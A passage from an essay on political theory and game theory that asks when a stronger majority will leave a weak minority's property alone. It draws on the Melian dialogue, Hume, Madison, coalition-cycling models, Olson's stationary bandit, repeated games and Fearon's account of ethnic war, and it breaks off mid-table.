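Thucydides reports a case in which the stronger side made this argument. In 416 BC, during its war with Sparta, Athens sent a fleet to the small island of Melos to demand submission and tribute. The Athenian envoys told the Melians that justice is at issue only between parties of equal power, while "the strong do what they can and the weak suffer what they must".

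The Melians appealed to Athens's own interest. They said Athens should preserve the custom of treating people in danger fairly, because it might one day need that custom itself, and that an attack would turn other neutral cities against it. The Athenian envoys replied that they were more worried about their own subjects, who would take Melian independence as a sign of Athenian weakness. The Melians refused to submit. After a siege, the Athenians killed the men they captured, enslaved the women and children, and settled the island themselves. Eleven years later, according to the historian Xenophon, news of a decisive naval defeat made the Athenians fear that they would suffer what they had done to Melos. Corinth and Thebes wanted Athens destroyed, but Sparta refused.

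The Melian argument was therefore not foolish, but it did not save Melos. The case also shows why inequality alone does not determine what the strong will do. Athens first offered to let the Melians keep their land in return for tribute, and it refused to let them stay neutral, even though they were harmless, because other people were watching. Nobody is watching in the same way how humans treat Hume's creatures, unless some humans take the creatures' side.

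### What is owed and what will happen

Glaucon's account and Hume's passage both bear on what the strong owe the weak and on what the strong will do to them, which can differ. Athens may have owed the Melians peace, but it killed them anyway. People who owed Hume's creatures no justice might still leave them their property out of kindness or lack of interest.

Most of the later dispute concerns what people owe to those too weak to resist. Theories of justice as mutual advantage define justice as the rules that self-interested people would accept because each gains from them. David Gauthier defended such a theory in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) and accepted that animals, the unborn and people born with severe disabilities fall outside it. He advised readers to trust "theory rather than intuition" when the two conflict (quoted in Van Schoelandt, *Three vulnerability objections to justice as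 mutual advantage*, 2022).

Brian Barry drew the opposite lesson in *Theories of Justice* (1989). He argued that people ordinarily think justice matters most where power is very unequal, so a theory in which justice lapses there is a theory of something else. Martha Nussbaum pressed a similar objection in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006) on behalf of people with disabilities, people in other countries and animals. This is a strong objection to a definition of justice, but it doesn't affect the prediction, since a valid claim would make the creatures safer only if the strong acted on it.

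Gauthier also differs from Hume in excluding people who have nothing to contribute rather than people who cannot retaliate. Eriksson (2022), in *Sharing with the vulnerable*, separates these two kinds of weakness, distinguishing people who cannot produce anything of value to others from people who cannot threaten or inconvenience them. A rich minority of two may be very productive and still unable to defend what it owns.

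Annette Baier reads Hume more charitably in *Hume on Resentment* (1980). She takes the equality he requires for justice to be the power to make others feel one's resentment. The *Treatise* had not listed this condition, and she thinks he added it because he was thinking about women. The *Treatise* had defended special duties of chastity for women, and it was natural to ask whether they had any part in making the conventions that imposed those duties. On her reading, Hume means that the weak cannot depend on conventions made by the strong, which leaves open that such conventions sometimes protect them. She notes that children have rights under laws that only adults make.

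Sugden defends Hume by arguing that he was explaining where moral feelings come from, and that he used "justice" for only some of them. A father's duty to care for his children comes from natural affection, and Hume did not regard it as any weaker than the duty to repay a debt. He also thought that the rich were morally obliged to help people in need. In his day every British parish had to support its destitute inhabitants out of local property taxes, so a duty of humanity could have the force of law. On this reading, Hume's creatures are owed a good deal of care, but he still denies them a right to property.

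### Can a convention include people who have nothing to offer?

Peter Vanderschraaf tried to answer the objection from within the theory in *Strategic Justice* (2019). As Eriksson describes it, his model is a repeated game in which people meet in changing pairs. In each pair, a provider produces a good and decides how much of it to offer the recipient. An active recipient can reject the offer and destroy the good, while an inactive one, like Hume's creatures, can do nothing. Most people are providers, active recipients and inactive recipients at different times, but a few may be inactive all their lives.

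The rule is that providers give half to anyone innocent. A provider who gives an innocent person less than half becomes guilty. Others then offer him nothing, and active recipients reject whatever he offers. A selfish provider therefore shares even with someone who can never repay or punish him, because other people will punish him if he does not. Providers also benefit from the rule when they are inactive themselves. Vanderschraaf calculates that someone who is inactive more than about 29 percent of the time does better under this rule than under one that excludes the inactive, even if he meets only inactive recipients when he is a provider.

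The construction proves that such a convention is possible. It assumes that the game has no known last round, that people know who is guilty, and that they will give up a good offer to punish. Above all, it assumes that they already expect one another to enforce the inclusive rule. Eriksson objects that selfish people would have no reason to choose this rule over one that shares with the temporarily inactive but not the permanently inactive, provided they can tell the two groups apart. Suppose 98 people produce 98 units and 2 can never produce anything. Sharing equally with everyone gives each person 0.98 units, while excluding the 2 gives each of the others 1. The same punishments could sustain the narrower rule just as well.

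Van Schoelandt distinguishes three complaints that Vanderschraaf's critics tend to conflate: that mutual advantage cannot protect the vulnerable, that it does not guarantee their protection, and that it probably will not protect them. The model is an answer only to the first. Van Schoelandt concedes the second and argues that defenders of the theory must deny that it is fair to demand a guarantee. Only the third matters for prediction, and he leaves it to further research.

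Sugden suggests how an inclusive rule could arise anyway. He gives the example of workers in some British working-class communities before the welfare state, who by custom took up a collection for a colleague who was ill. In his model, a worker who fails to contribute loses his good standing, and with it his claim to help, until he contributes again. This custom benefits everyone who can pay. But once it exists, the rule "everyone who is well should contribute" can easily become "everyone who is well should contribute if they can", and a worker who can never pay then keeps his good standing. Humanity or habit may lead the others to include him, and self-interest then keeps each of them paying for him. Sugden denies that this makes the relationship mutually advantageous, since nobody would have made a separate agreement with that worker. He does not think it matters whether we call the result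 justice.

The same mechanism could protect property if people treated anyone who robbed the 2 as guilty and refused to deal with him. That would deter a lone robber or a small gang. But if all 98 switch together to a rule that leaves the 2 unprotected, none of them is guilty under the new rule, and nobody is left to punish them.

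## 1787 to the 1980s: why a winning majority does not stay together

In 1787 James Madison was campaigning for a constitution that would join thirteen American states under a stronger national government. Critics complained that majorities in the states were already trampling on minorities. In *Federalist* 10, a newspaper essay, Madison argued that this would happen less in a bigger republic, because a majority there would seldom agree to rob a minority.

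### Many interests

Madison was concerned about "the superior force of an interested and overbearing majority", a phrase quoted in an essay in the journal Starting Points. Voting can defeat a minority with bad intentions, but not a majority. He saw only two remedies. Either a majority must not have the same oppressive motive at the same time, or its members must be unable to act on it together. He thought a large republic would help with both. It contains more kinds of people, so fewer motives are common to most of them, and those who do share a motive find it harder to discover how many of them there are. He expected projects such as abolishing debts and dividing property equally to spread less easily across a union than within one state.

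James Madison argued in *Federalist* 51 (1788) that a variety of interests protects minorities, just as a multitude of religious sects keeps any one of them from persecuting the rest. He expected the majority in tiny Rhode Island to oppress people repeatedly if the state were left to itself. In 1786, its legislature had tried to make creditors accept paper money that was rapidly losing value.

A majority for plundering a minority could be less likely to form in a republic with more groups. Suppose the groups are equal in size and each has a 30 percent chance of wanting to plunder some minority, independently of the others. The chance that a majority of the groups want to do so is about 22 percent with three groups and under 3 percent with 21.

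The argument is weakest in assuming that the groups are independent. If one preacher or one newspaper can turn all 21 groups against the minority at once, they protect it no better than three groups would. Greed is also a motive almost everyone shares. If the minority is very rich, farmers, merchants and Baptists may all want its money, however much they disagree about everything else.

Alexis de Tocqueville, a French magistrate who toured the United States in 1831 and 1832, was less confident than Madison. In *Democracy in America* (1835), he asks where an American can turn if the majority wrongs him. Public opinion is the majority's opinion, the legislature represents the majority, and juries and police are drawn from it. He describes a crowd in Baltimore that destroyed the offices of a newspaper for opposing the War of 1812. The militia was called but did not come. When the authorities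 put the journalists in prison for their own safety, the crowd broke in and killed one of them, and a jury acquitted the ringleaders.

Tocqueville did see some restraints. The national majority had few officials of its own, so it had to rely on towns and counties to carry out its wishes, and they could delay. But this protects a minority only from a national majority, and the Baltimore journalists faced a local one.

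### No division is safe

Even if a majority wants to take other people's property, its members have to agree on who gets what. In the twentieth century, economists and political scientists showed how hard that is.

Three groups of equal size, A, B and C, hold 100 each. Any two can outvote the third and redistribute all 300 as they like.

| Proposal | A | B | C | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 100 | 100 | |
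| A and B rob C | 150 | 150 | 0 | A, B |
| C offers B a better deal | 0 | 180 | 120 | B, C |
| A offers C a better deal | 130 | 0 | 170 | A, C |
| B offers A a better deal | 150 | 150 | 0 | A, B |

The last row is the same as the second, so the groups can repeat the sequence forever. Political scientists call this cycling. No division of the 300 would end it, because at least one group always has something, and the other two can both gain by taking it and splitting it.

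This is also true of the equal division the groups started from, which is bad news for anyone who hopes that cycling will prevent robbery altogether. A and B can always gain by robbing C. But they cannot count on keeping what they take, because C has nothing left to lose and will accept a smaller share than either of them would. The victim of the last robbery is the cheapest partner for the next one. (This assumes that C survives with its vote. A coalition that can eliminate its victims for good need not fear their counter-offers.)

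A group that is equally likely to end up in any position expects to have 100 on average, since the total is always 300. It would also have 100 if everyone's property were secure, so a group that dislikes risk prefers security. The more it dislikes risk, the more it would give up for security. If its satisfaction rises with the square root of its wealth, a two-thirds chance of 150 and a one-third chance of nothing is worth the same to it as a guaranteed 67. It would therefore give up to a third of its property to keep the rest safe.

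With 98 robbers and 2 victims, this reason for restraint is much weaker. Suppose 100 people own 100 each and draw lots to decide which 2 the others will rob. Each has a 98 percent chance of ending up with about 102 and a 2 percent chance of losing everything. Someone with the same attitude to risk would pay only 2 to avoid the draw. The 98 also normally know before they vote that they are safe. The argument therefore works only if there is real doubt about who is in danger or a good chance that the first robbery will lead to others.

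### Why stop at two victims?

There is good reason to expect further robberies. After the 98 have robbed the 2, the 2 can propose to 49 of the robbers that the 51 of them take everything from the other 49. If the 2 ask only for their original 100 each, each of the 49 who switch sides ends up with 200, instead of the 102 they would have kept by staying loyal to the 98.

William Riker generalised this in *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962). He argued that when one side's gain is the other side's loss, and everyone knows how everyone else will vote, a coalition will be just large enough to win. If 51 members can already win, a fifty-second adds nothing, takes a share of the gains and leaves one fewer person to take from. Riker thought oversized coalitions break up for this reason, and pointed to the quarrels among the victors after the Napoleonic Wars and both world wars.

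Riker's principle therefore predicts many victims rather than few. If voters redistributed property purely for profit, 51 people would rob 49, and 98 would rarely rob 2. This makes a small minority look safer than a large one, but people who do attack small minorities evidently act for reasons outside Riker's model. They may hate or fear their victims, or prefer victims who cannot fight back. In Riker's model, the losers accept the result of the vote, but 49 people who are about to lose everything probably would not. Riker also allowed that leaders who are unsure of their support recruit more members than they need.

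### Choosing the rule before knowing who will lose

People who foresee all this could try to change the voting rule. In *The Calculus of Consent*, also published in 1962, James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock imagined people choosing a constitution without knowing which side they would be on in later disputes. A selfish person in that position has to consider how each voting rule would treat him if he lost.

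The larger the share of votes a law requires, the less often other people can pass laws that harm a given voter. But negotiating also becomes slower and more expensive, and under unanimity any single voter can hold out for a bribe. A person choosing a voting rule wants the smallest total loss from harmful laws and negotiation. Suppose, with invented figures, that he would lose 40 from harmful laws and 5 from negotiation under simple majority rule, 20 and 12 under a two-thirds rule, and 0 and 100 under unanimity. The totals are 45, 32 and 100, so he chooses two-thirds. Buchanan and Tullock expected people to demand the most agreement for changes to property rights, where losing could be ruinous.

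A two-thirds rule would not protect the 2, however, because 98 votes out of 100 satisfy any threshold up to 98 percent. A demanding rule protects minorities that are large enough to block a law, but it can weaken smaller ones. Suppose two parties on a council have 40 seats each and a third has 20. If a law needs 51 votes, any two parties can pass it, so both large parties have a reason to seek the small party's support. If a law needs 67 votes, it can pass only when both large parties agree, and their 80 votes are then enough, so the small party's votes cannot change the result.

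Demanding rules also protect existing arrangements, including unjust ones. Opponents of civil rights laws in the United States Senate delayed them for decades with the filibuster, which blocks a vote by prolonging debate. Levitsky and Ziblatt (2025), in *When Should the Majority Rule?*, call limits on majorities essential to modern democracy but warn that some of them subvert it. The political scientist Douglas Rae showed in 1969 that simple majority rule gives someone who does not know his future opinions the best chance of getting his way, if a bad law does as much harm as the lack of a good one. Buchanan and Tullock's conclusion depends on the bad law doing more harm, which is a reasonable assumption for expropriation but not for every kind of law.

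### McKelvey and Miller

Cycling can occur in votes on policy as well as in fights over money. When policies differ in two or more ways, such as the tax rate and the amount spent on schools, there is almost never one that beats every alternative. In 1976 Richard McKelvey proved that when there is none, a series of majority votes can lead from any policy to any other, including one that nearly everybody dislikes. Each vote pits the current policy against one rival, and the winner goes on to the next vote. Whoever chooses the rivals can therefore have enormous power.

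In the game with three groups, C can get almost everything in two votes. C first proposes to take A's 100 and share it equally with B, so that B and C have 150 each. Then C offers A 10 for its help in taking B's 150. A accepts because it has nothing, and C ends up with 290.

B gained 50 in the first vote and lost 150 in the second. If it had foreseen the second vote, it would have refused to help rob A. McKelvey's result assumes that people vote for whichever of the two options they prefer at that moment. Later work by McKelvey and others showed that more farsighted voters and ordinary legislative procedures confine outcomes to a narrower range.

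Many political scientists took the theorem as bad news for democracy, because it seemed to make the results of voting arbitrary. But in *Pluralism and Social Choice* (1983), Nicholas Miller argued that unstable policies help to keep the political system stable. If no majority is permanent, people who lose a vote can hope to win a later one by drawing some of the winners away, which gives them a reason to keep obeying the rules instead of taking up arms. The winners also have a reason to be moderate, since they may later need the losers' votes or be subject to their decisions.

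Anthony McGann developed the idea into a defence of majority rule and proportional elections. He argued that because the losers can buy off some of the winners, the winners will treat them well enough that they don't try. In an early paper, *Multipartism and The "Kinder" Majority*, the political scientist Yuhui Li found a gap in this argument. Even an equal division can lose to another proposal, so treating the losers well does not remove their motive to break up the coalition. Cycling alone would make the results random, and a random result can be very unequal.

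To fill the gap, Li turns to research on universalism, the practice of giving every legislator a share instead of favouring a bare majority. In 1979 Barry Weingast explained that legislators do this because they don't know who will be in the winning coalition. Suppose each of three districts wants a project that costs 90 and is worth 120 to it, and all three split the cost of whatever is built. If a random pair of districts builds only its own two projects, each winner gains 60 and the loser loses 60, so a district gains 20 on average. If they build all three, each gains 30 for certain.

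Here even someone indifferent to risk prefers to include everyone, because each extra project creates wealth. Seizing property creates none. Unless the seizure also destroys something, average wealth is the same with or without it, so only people who dislike risk have a reason to prefer the inclusive rule.

### When the victims are productive

A 2008 paper in the journal *Public Choice* models a society in which any group of people can form a coalition to fight over how to distribute what the society produces. A stable distribution exists if each additional person adds sufficiently more to production than the one before, and an equal distribution may be among the stable ones. If additional people add less than that, no distribution is stable.

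To see how the condition works, suppose that *n* people working together produce *n*² units a year. The first person adds 1 unit and the hundredth adds 199. All 100 produce 10,000, or 100 each. If 98 of them throw out the other 2, they produce 9,604, or 98 each, so each of them loses 2 units a year. No smaller group does better either. But if the last 2 people add only 100 units between them, the remaining 98 still produce 9,900 and have about 101 each. They would then profit from expelling the 2. (This is an illustration, and much simpler than the model in the paper.)

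So being productive protects the 2 only if they contribute more than they receive and the others would lose that contribution by mistreating them. If the 98 can force the 2 to work, as the humans can with Hume's creatures, they can take the property and keep the output. The example also leaves out savings. If the 2 have accumulated a large fortune, the 98 may each be willing to lose 2 units a year to get it.

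### The cost of changing sides

Everything so far assumes that B loses nothing by abandoning A and joining C. In practice, a politician who changes sides may lose his party's support, and an ordinary voter may lose his friends.

Suppose that A and B have robbed C and hold 150 each, and that B would lose *d* by deserting A. To win B over, C has to offer more than 150 + *d*, which leaves C less than 150 − *d*. C can therefore recover almost 150 if *d* is zero, but less than 50 if *d* is 100. Once *d* reaches 150, C would have to offer B more than the entire 300, so the coalition of A and B is safe.

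This is the central idea of Li's *Dividing the Rulers* (2019). He argues that minorities get their bargaining power from divisions among the winners, and that institutions that hold majorities together suppress minority interests. On this view, a government with a large but quarrelsome majority is less dangerous than one with a smaller, disciplined one. One-party authoritarian states are the extreme case, because they lack uncertainty about who will win next.

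Li tested the idea with a laboratory game in which players at separate tables bargained over repeated rounds, and he varied the cost of defecting from the winning side. He compared how much the initial losers accumulated at different defection costs, then made the same comparison for the players who were losing at the time. The first comparison matters most for a minority's long-run safety, because a player who loses the first round but joins the winners in the second suffers only briefly, whereas one who loses every round is in the position of a persecuted minority. A laboratory experiment cannot establish how much real politicians and voters lose by defecting, or how far loyalty to a religion or a nation increases that loss.

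Other experiments have examined how much majorities exclude people when nothing binds the majority's members together. The usual benchmark is a model that David Baron and John Ferejohn published in 1989. One member, picked at random, proposes a division, and if a majority rejects it, another random draw decides who proposes next. Suppose three patient members are dividing 300. Each expects to get 100 on average if bargaining continues, so the proposer offers 100 to one of the others, keeps 200 and leaves the third with nothing.

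Agranov, Eraslan and Tergiman (2024), in *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty*, studied a version in which the amount to divide may grow if the members wait. Under unanimity nobody can be left out, so everyone is willing to wait when waiting is worthwhile, but under majority rule a member may accept a poor deal today because he fears exclusion tomorrow. The experiment supported this broad comparison, but players under majority rule behaved quite differently from the model's exact predictions. Agranov and colleagues attribute this to players sharing more equally, and facing a lower risk of being left out of later agreements, than the model predicted. This is encouraging for minorities, though laboratory players start as equals and have no history of hating each other.

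The results are grimmer when a group has to divide a loss. In majority-rule experiments of this kind, most of the proposals that passed put an extreme share of the loss on a few members. A small minority may therefore be safer when a majority votes on sharing out its wealth than when it votes on who should bear a burden, such as a new tax or a polluting factory.

### Majorities that do not divide

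The argument from cycling fails when one fixed division, such as race or religion, unites the majority. If A and B share a religion and would never side with C against each other, B will refuse even if C offers B all 300. A and B may keep quarrelling about their shares, but C gets nothing under any split they consider.

Madison described such a case at the convention that drafted the Constitution, where he said that "the mere distinction of colour" had served as grounds for "the most oppressive dominion ever exercised by man over man". He owned slaves himself, and the large republic he defended protected slavery for more than seventy years. Tocqueville asked a resident of Pennsylvania why free Black men, who could legally vote there, stayed away from the polls. The man said they feared mistreatment and that officials were too weak to enforce a law the majority did not support. In 1838 the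 state restricted the vote to white men.

Political scientists disagree about how fixed such divisions are. Donald Horowitz argued that in deeply divided new democracies, an election is little more than a census of ethnic groups. Li doubts that any society has only one division. However hostile two ethnic groups are, each contains employers and workers, importers and exporters, and people who pay more in tax than they receive. He thinks the important question is whether politicians benefit from exploiting these differences. A majority party has many more legislators than there are cabinet posts, so some of them would have better prospects if it split. Proportional elections let them keep their seats when they leave, and Li reports that parliamentary systems with such elections rarely have a majority party, whatever their ethnic make-up.

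India lends some support to Li's view. About four-fifths of Indians are Hindus, but caste, language and region divide them, and the Hindu-nationalist Bharatiya Janata Party won no more than about 37 percent of the vote in any national election through 2024. It still won a majority of seats in 2014 and 2019. After the 2014 victory, the Journal of Democracy published a set of essays on whether India was following Sri Lanka in putting the majority's will above minority rights.

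Sri Lanka shows why a split in the majority may not be enough to protect a minority. The Sinhalese, about 70 percent of the population in the 1950s, had two large rival parties, so either could have gained from an alliance with the Tamil minority. Instead, before the 1956 election, both promised Sinhalese voters that Sinhala would be the only official language. In 1957 the new prime minister, S. W. R. D. Bandaranaike, agreed with the main Tamil leader to give Tamil areas some self-government. The rival party and many Buddhist monks campaigned against the agreement, and he abandoned it in 1958, because losing Sinhalese votes would have hurt him more than winning Tamil votes would have helped.

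A minority of 2 is in a weaker position still. If the other 98 split 60 to 38, the 2 can't change the result, because 60 is already a majority and 38 plus 2 is only 40. They decide the result only when the split is almost exactly even. Even then, a party has no reason to help them if doing so would lose it more than 2 of its own supporters.

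## Repeated games: when leaving a weaker group alone pays

A minority with too few votes to bargain with may still have something the majority will want in the future, such as taxes, trade or skilled work. Whether this protects the minority depends on how much the majority cares about the future. Game theorists study this with repeated games, which Kavka and Hampton used to answer Gauthier's reading of Hobbes.

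### The folk theorem

Suppose two neighbours play Gauthier's prisoner's dilemma every year, and each keeps the peace until the other attacks, then attacks every year afterwards. Attacking first brings a player 4 instead of 3 this year, but 2 instead of 3 in every later year. If players value a payoff next year at δ times the same payoff today, those later losses are worth δ/(1 − δ) today. This is at least as large as the gain of 1 from attacking if δ is one half or more, so the neighbours must be at least that patient to keep the peace.

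Game theorists call the general result the folk theorem, because many of them knew it in the 1950s before anyone had published a proof. In 1971 James Friedman proved that patient players can sustain any outcome that all of them prefer to some equilibrium of the one-off game. If anyone departs from the preferred outcome, everyone switches to that equilibrium permanently. The threat is believable because nobody would gain by refusing to carry it out.

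Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, allowed for harsher punishments. A player's reservation value is the lowest payoff the others can force on him when he responds as well as he can. In their two-player proof, if either player deviates, each acts to limit the other's best possible payoff to his reservation value for a fixed number of rounds. This threat lets two patient players sustain any outcome that gives each of them more than his reservation value. With three or more players, the result requires an extra condition, because the players must be able to reward those who carry out a punishment. If two partners always gain and lose together, for example, nobody can punish one while rewarding the other.

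The political theorist Michael Taylor used this reasoning against Hobbes in *Anarchy and Cooperation* (1976). He argued that people who deal with one another repeatedly can cooperate as long as enough others do, so the prisoner's dilemma alone does not prove that they need a state. In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), Robert Axelrod described two tournaments in which computer programs played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The winner both times was "tit for tat", which cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move. Axelrod saw the same pattern in the trenches of the First World War, where units that faced each other for weeks often stopped shooting to kill. Commanders eventually ended these truces by ordering raids.

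It is doubtful how far this extends to large societies. In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993), Mancur Olson accepts that small groups can keep order by agreement, and cites hunter-gatherer bands of 50 to 100 people. In a band that size, each family gets a noticeable share of the benefits of peace, and can cooperate only if its neighbours do. In a society of a million, a person who helps to keep order bears the whole burden of doing so and gets about a millionth of the benefit. Olson says that no one has ever found a large society that established order by an agreement among its members.

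The community of 100 is small enough to pass Olson's test, but the 2 cannot retaliate in kind, as Axelrod's soldiers could by shooting back. If the 98 rob them, the 2 cannot rob the 98 in return and can only punish the 98 by ceasing to be useful.

### What a weaker group can withhold

Suppose the stronger group can seize everything the weaker group owns, which is worth *W* to it, and then gets nothing more. Or it can leave the weaker group alone and receive *r* every year, starting now, in taxes and gains from trade. The yearly payments are worth *r* + δ*r* + δ²*r* and so on, which adds up to *r*/(1 − δ). The stronger group therefore does at least as well by abstaining if

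*r*/(1 − δ) ≥ *W*.

If *W* is 100 and *r* is 8, δ must be at least 0.92. But a seizure may also frighten other people into producing less. If the stronger group loses another 5 a year this way, its total loss is 13 a year, and δ must be at least 0.87. If the weaker group contributes only 1 a year and the seizure frightens nobody else, δ must be at least 0.99. The last column of the table converts each δ into a yearly discount rate.

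| Situation | Yearly loss from seizing 100 | Lowest δ at which abstaining pays | Highest discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weaker group contributes 8 | 8 | 0.92 | 8.7% |
| It contributes 8, and others take fright | 13 | 0.87 | 14.9% |
| It contributes 1, and nobody takes fright | 1 | 0.99 | 1.0% |

The discount factor also has to include the chance that the stronger group loses power before it can collect later gains. A ruler who values next year's gains at 0.97 of this year's, and has a 95 percent chance of keeping power, has an effective δ of about 0.92. He only just abstains in the first case. If his chance of keeping power drops to 85 percent, his δ falls to about 0.82 and he seizes the property in all three cases.

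A weaker group that has done nothing wrong can still become unsafe if its contribution shrinks. In the thirteenth century, English kings taxed the country's few thousand Jews so heavily that by the 1280s they could pay little more. Edward I expelled them in 1290, taking their houses and the debts Christians owed them, and Parliament granted him a very large tax the same year. Religious hostility also mattered a great deal, but earlier kings had shared it and still kept the Jews in England as a source of revenue.

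Whether seizure pays also depends on the kind of property. If half the value of a business lies in its owner's skill and contacts, seizing it yields only 50, and a δ of 0.84 is enough to protect it. Land and gold lack this protection because they keep their value whoever holds them. But skill protects an owner only if he can refuse to use it for his robbers, which Hume's creatures could not do.

### Olson's stationary bandit

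Olson found a historical example of this choice in 1920s China, where warlords ruled much of the country. One of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, taxed his subjects heavily but used his army to suppress bandits, defeating the large roving band led by a man known as White Wolf. Most of his subjects apparently preferred him to the bandits, and Olson wondered why people would choose a thief who stayed over thieves who moved on.

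Olson argued that a roving bandit takes everything he can carry, because whatever he leaves will go to the next bandit. People who expect such visits produce little, so there is soon not much to steal. A bandit who settles down and keeps other thieves out can take a share every year. His victims keep the rest, so they have a reason to work and save, and he has a reason to stop anyone from killing or injuring them. He may build roads or dig canals if these add enough to his revenue. Olson thought that most governments of large populations began this way and that talk of a social contract came later.

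But the settled bandit still takes as much as he can. Suppose a community would earn 100 without taxes, and every percentage point of tax reduces its income by 1. The bandit collects the most at a rate of 50 percent, when he gets 25 from an income of 50. A majority that sets the tax and keeps the proceeds would choose a lower rate, because its members also earn part of the income that the tax destroys. The table compares what each would receive, counting the majority's after-tax earnings as well as the revenue.

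| Tax rate | Total income | Ruler | Majority earning a third of income | Majority earning three-quarters of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 0 | 33 | 75 |
| 25% | 75 | 19 | 38 | 61 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 33 | 44 |
| 60% | 40 | 24 | 29 | 36 |

The poorer majority does best at 25 percent and the richer one at zero. Olson says that a ruling group has a more "encompassing interest" the larger its share of the society's income, and that this makes it more careful about damaging the economy. "The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule" (1996), by Martin McGuire and Olson, works out the mathematics and shows that even an entirely selfish majority would not redistribute anything to itself if its share of the economy were large enough.

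The 98 would normally earn nearly all of the income, so their stake in the economy protects the 2, but only if everyone pays the tax. If the 98 can tax only the 2, the tax does not reduce their own earnings, and they will tax the 2 exactly as an autocrat would, at 50 percent in this example. A rule that taxes must apply to everyone alike therefore protects a small minority far more than the majority's stake in the economy does.

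Small bands of robbers have even less reason to hold back. Olson observes that a lobby representing 1 percent of a country's earning power gains by taking more until each extra dollar it takes costs society about a hundred. By the same reasoning, the 4 people who rob 2 neighbours bear only a small part of the loss if trade in the community declines.

Olson's reasoning, which *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) applies to AI, also depends on what the ruler wants. Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) doubts that men like Stalin and Mao behaved as profit-maximisers. Stalin's rule supports this doubt. From 1930, his government seized the farms of the more successful peasants and deported well over a million people, and famine followed. Olson allows that autocrats spend heavily on armies and prestige, but a ruler who wants revenue for his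 army still has a reason to keep good farmers on their land. Stalin also wanted control over the countryside, and accepted lost harvests to get it.

Even a ruler who fits the theory offers his subjects little more than survival. Olson compares him to a rancher rather than a wolf, because a rancher protects his cattle and gives them water, but ranchers eventually sell their cattle for slaughter. Some groups are not worth keeping even on these terms. Olson says hunter-gatherers had little or no reason to take slaves, because a captive could not produce enough beyond his own food to make guarding him worthwhile. Others might leave people alone if they were worthless as slaves, but that would not protect them if they lived on land that somebody wanted.

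### Robbery can be an equilibrium too

Repeated interaction does not guarantee that a minority will be safe. The folk theorem shows that an infinitely repeated game has many equilibrium outcomes (Rasmusen 1992). Some are peaceful and fair, but in others the stronger group robs the weaker one every year.

Suppose the weaker group can produce 20 a year, gets nothing if it doesn't work, and finds the work worthwhile only if it keeps at least 4. The stronger group has a δ of 0.9 and can take any amount of the harvest, but if it takes more than the customary levy, the weaker group never produces again. Taking the whole harvest once is worth 20 to the stronger group, and a yearly levy is worth ten times its amount, so a levy of at least 2 is enough to deter it from taking everything. The weaker group will keep producing as long as the levy is no more than 16, which leaves it at least 4.

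So every levy from 2 to 16 can last indefinitely. At 2, the weaker group is fairly prosperous, and at 16 it is no better off than if it had stopped work. Greater patience only lowers the smallest levy the stronger group will accept, and a group that would accept 2 may still insist on 16. Which levy they settle on depends on custom, bargaining and what each side expects of the other. Schaefer and Sohn raised this difficulty about using repeated games to interpret Hobbes.

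Repeated play can also keep the 98 united against the 2. If the 98 refuse to trade with anyone who deals fairly with the 2, each of them has a selfish reason to join in the robbery, even if he dislikes it. In the segregated American South, white people who openly supported equal rights risked boycotts, and sometimes violence, from other white people.

### Last rounds and small groups

Restraint can also collapse if everyone knows when the relationship will end. Suppose the weaker group plans to emigrate in ten years. The stronger group would like to collect 8 a year for nine years and seize the remaining property in the tenth. But the weaker group can foresee this and will move its wealth out in the ninth year. The stronger group can foresee that too, so it will seize the wealth in the eighth year, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier year, back to the present. Fudenberg and Maskin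 give the standard case, a prisoner's dilemma with a fixed number of rounds, whose only equilibrium is for both players to defect every time.

People do not usually reason this strictly. Fudenberg and Maskin say that anecdotes and experiments suggest cooperation is likely when the number of rounds is large but finite. One explanation is that each player thinks there is a small chance that the other will stubbornly return cooperation for cooperation, and both have a reason to encourage this belief about themselves. An uncertain end also threatens cooperation much less than a known one, because a 5 percent chance each year that the relationship will end lowers δ by only 5 percent.

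A ruler who expects to lose power soon is the more common danger. Olson says such a ruler gains by seizing any asset that is worth more now than the taxes it will yield during his remaining time. Suppose a farm worth 100 yields 8 a year in taxes. Ignoring interest, a king who expects to reign for 20 more years leaves it alone because he will collect 160, while one who expects to reign for 5 takes it because he would collect only 40. Olson thinks this gave subjects reason to mean it when they wished the king a long life. A promise never to confiscate anything would give them little protection, because the king could overrule any judge who tried to enforce it.

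A very small minority has little trade to withdraw, but it also has less to steal, so its size does not necessarily make it unsafe. If the 2 own 100 each and contribute 8 each a year, *W* is 200 and *r* is 16, and the required δ is still 0.92. The 2 are in more danger if they are rich in land or savings but contribute little each year, since *W* is then large compared with *r*.

A minority's small size does weaken its protection in other ways. If all 98 share in the contribution, each would lose only about 0.16 a year by driving the 2 away, so even a mild dislike of them could outweigh the loss. The 2 may also be easy to replace. A community will think carefully before robbing its only 2 doctors, but if the 2 are among 20 shopkeepers, the other 18 will gain their customers. If other people think they could be robbed too, their fear may therefore protect a small minority more than its own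 trade does.

### When the majority will soon control the state

So far we have assumed that the stronger group is equally strong every year. In work on ethnic war that he began in the early 1990s, James Fearon examined what happens when its power is about to grow. He started from the idea, set out in *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), that fighting destroys lives and wealth, so there should be some settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. When they fight anyway, we need to explain why they did not reach that settlement. Lake and Rothchild (1996), in *Containing Fear*, point out that this holds however much the two groups dislike each other. The Czechs and Slovaks disagreed over how to share the resources of their common state, but they divided the state peacefully.

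Fearon's explanation was that a majority may be unable to make a believable promise. If the majority in a new state will soon control the police and the army, the minority can either fight for independence now, while the state is still weak, or accept the state. If it accepts, the majority consolidates its power and then decides how to treat the minority. The minority can still rebel then, but its chances will be worse.

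Suppose the two groups are dividing benefits worth 100, and each loses 10 in a war, whoever wins. The minority has a 40 percent chance of winning everything if it fights now and a 10 percent chance if it fights later.

| Outcome | Minority expects | Majority expects |
|---|---|---|
| War now | 30 | 50 |
| War after the majority consolidates | 0 | 80 |
| Peace, with a promise that the majority keeps | 40 | 60 |
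| Peace, with a promise that the majority breaks | about 0 | about 100 |

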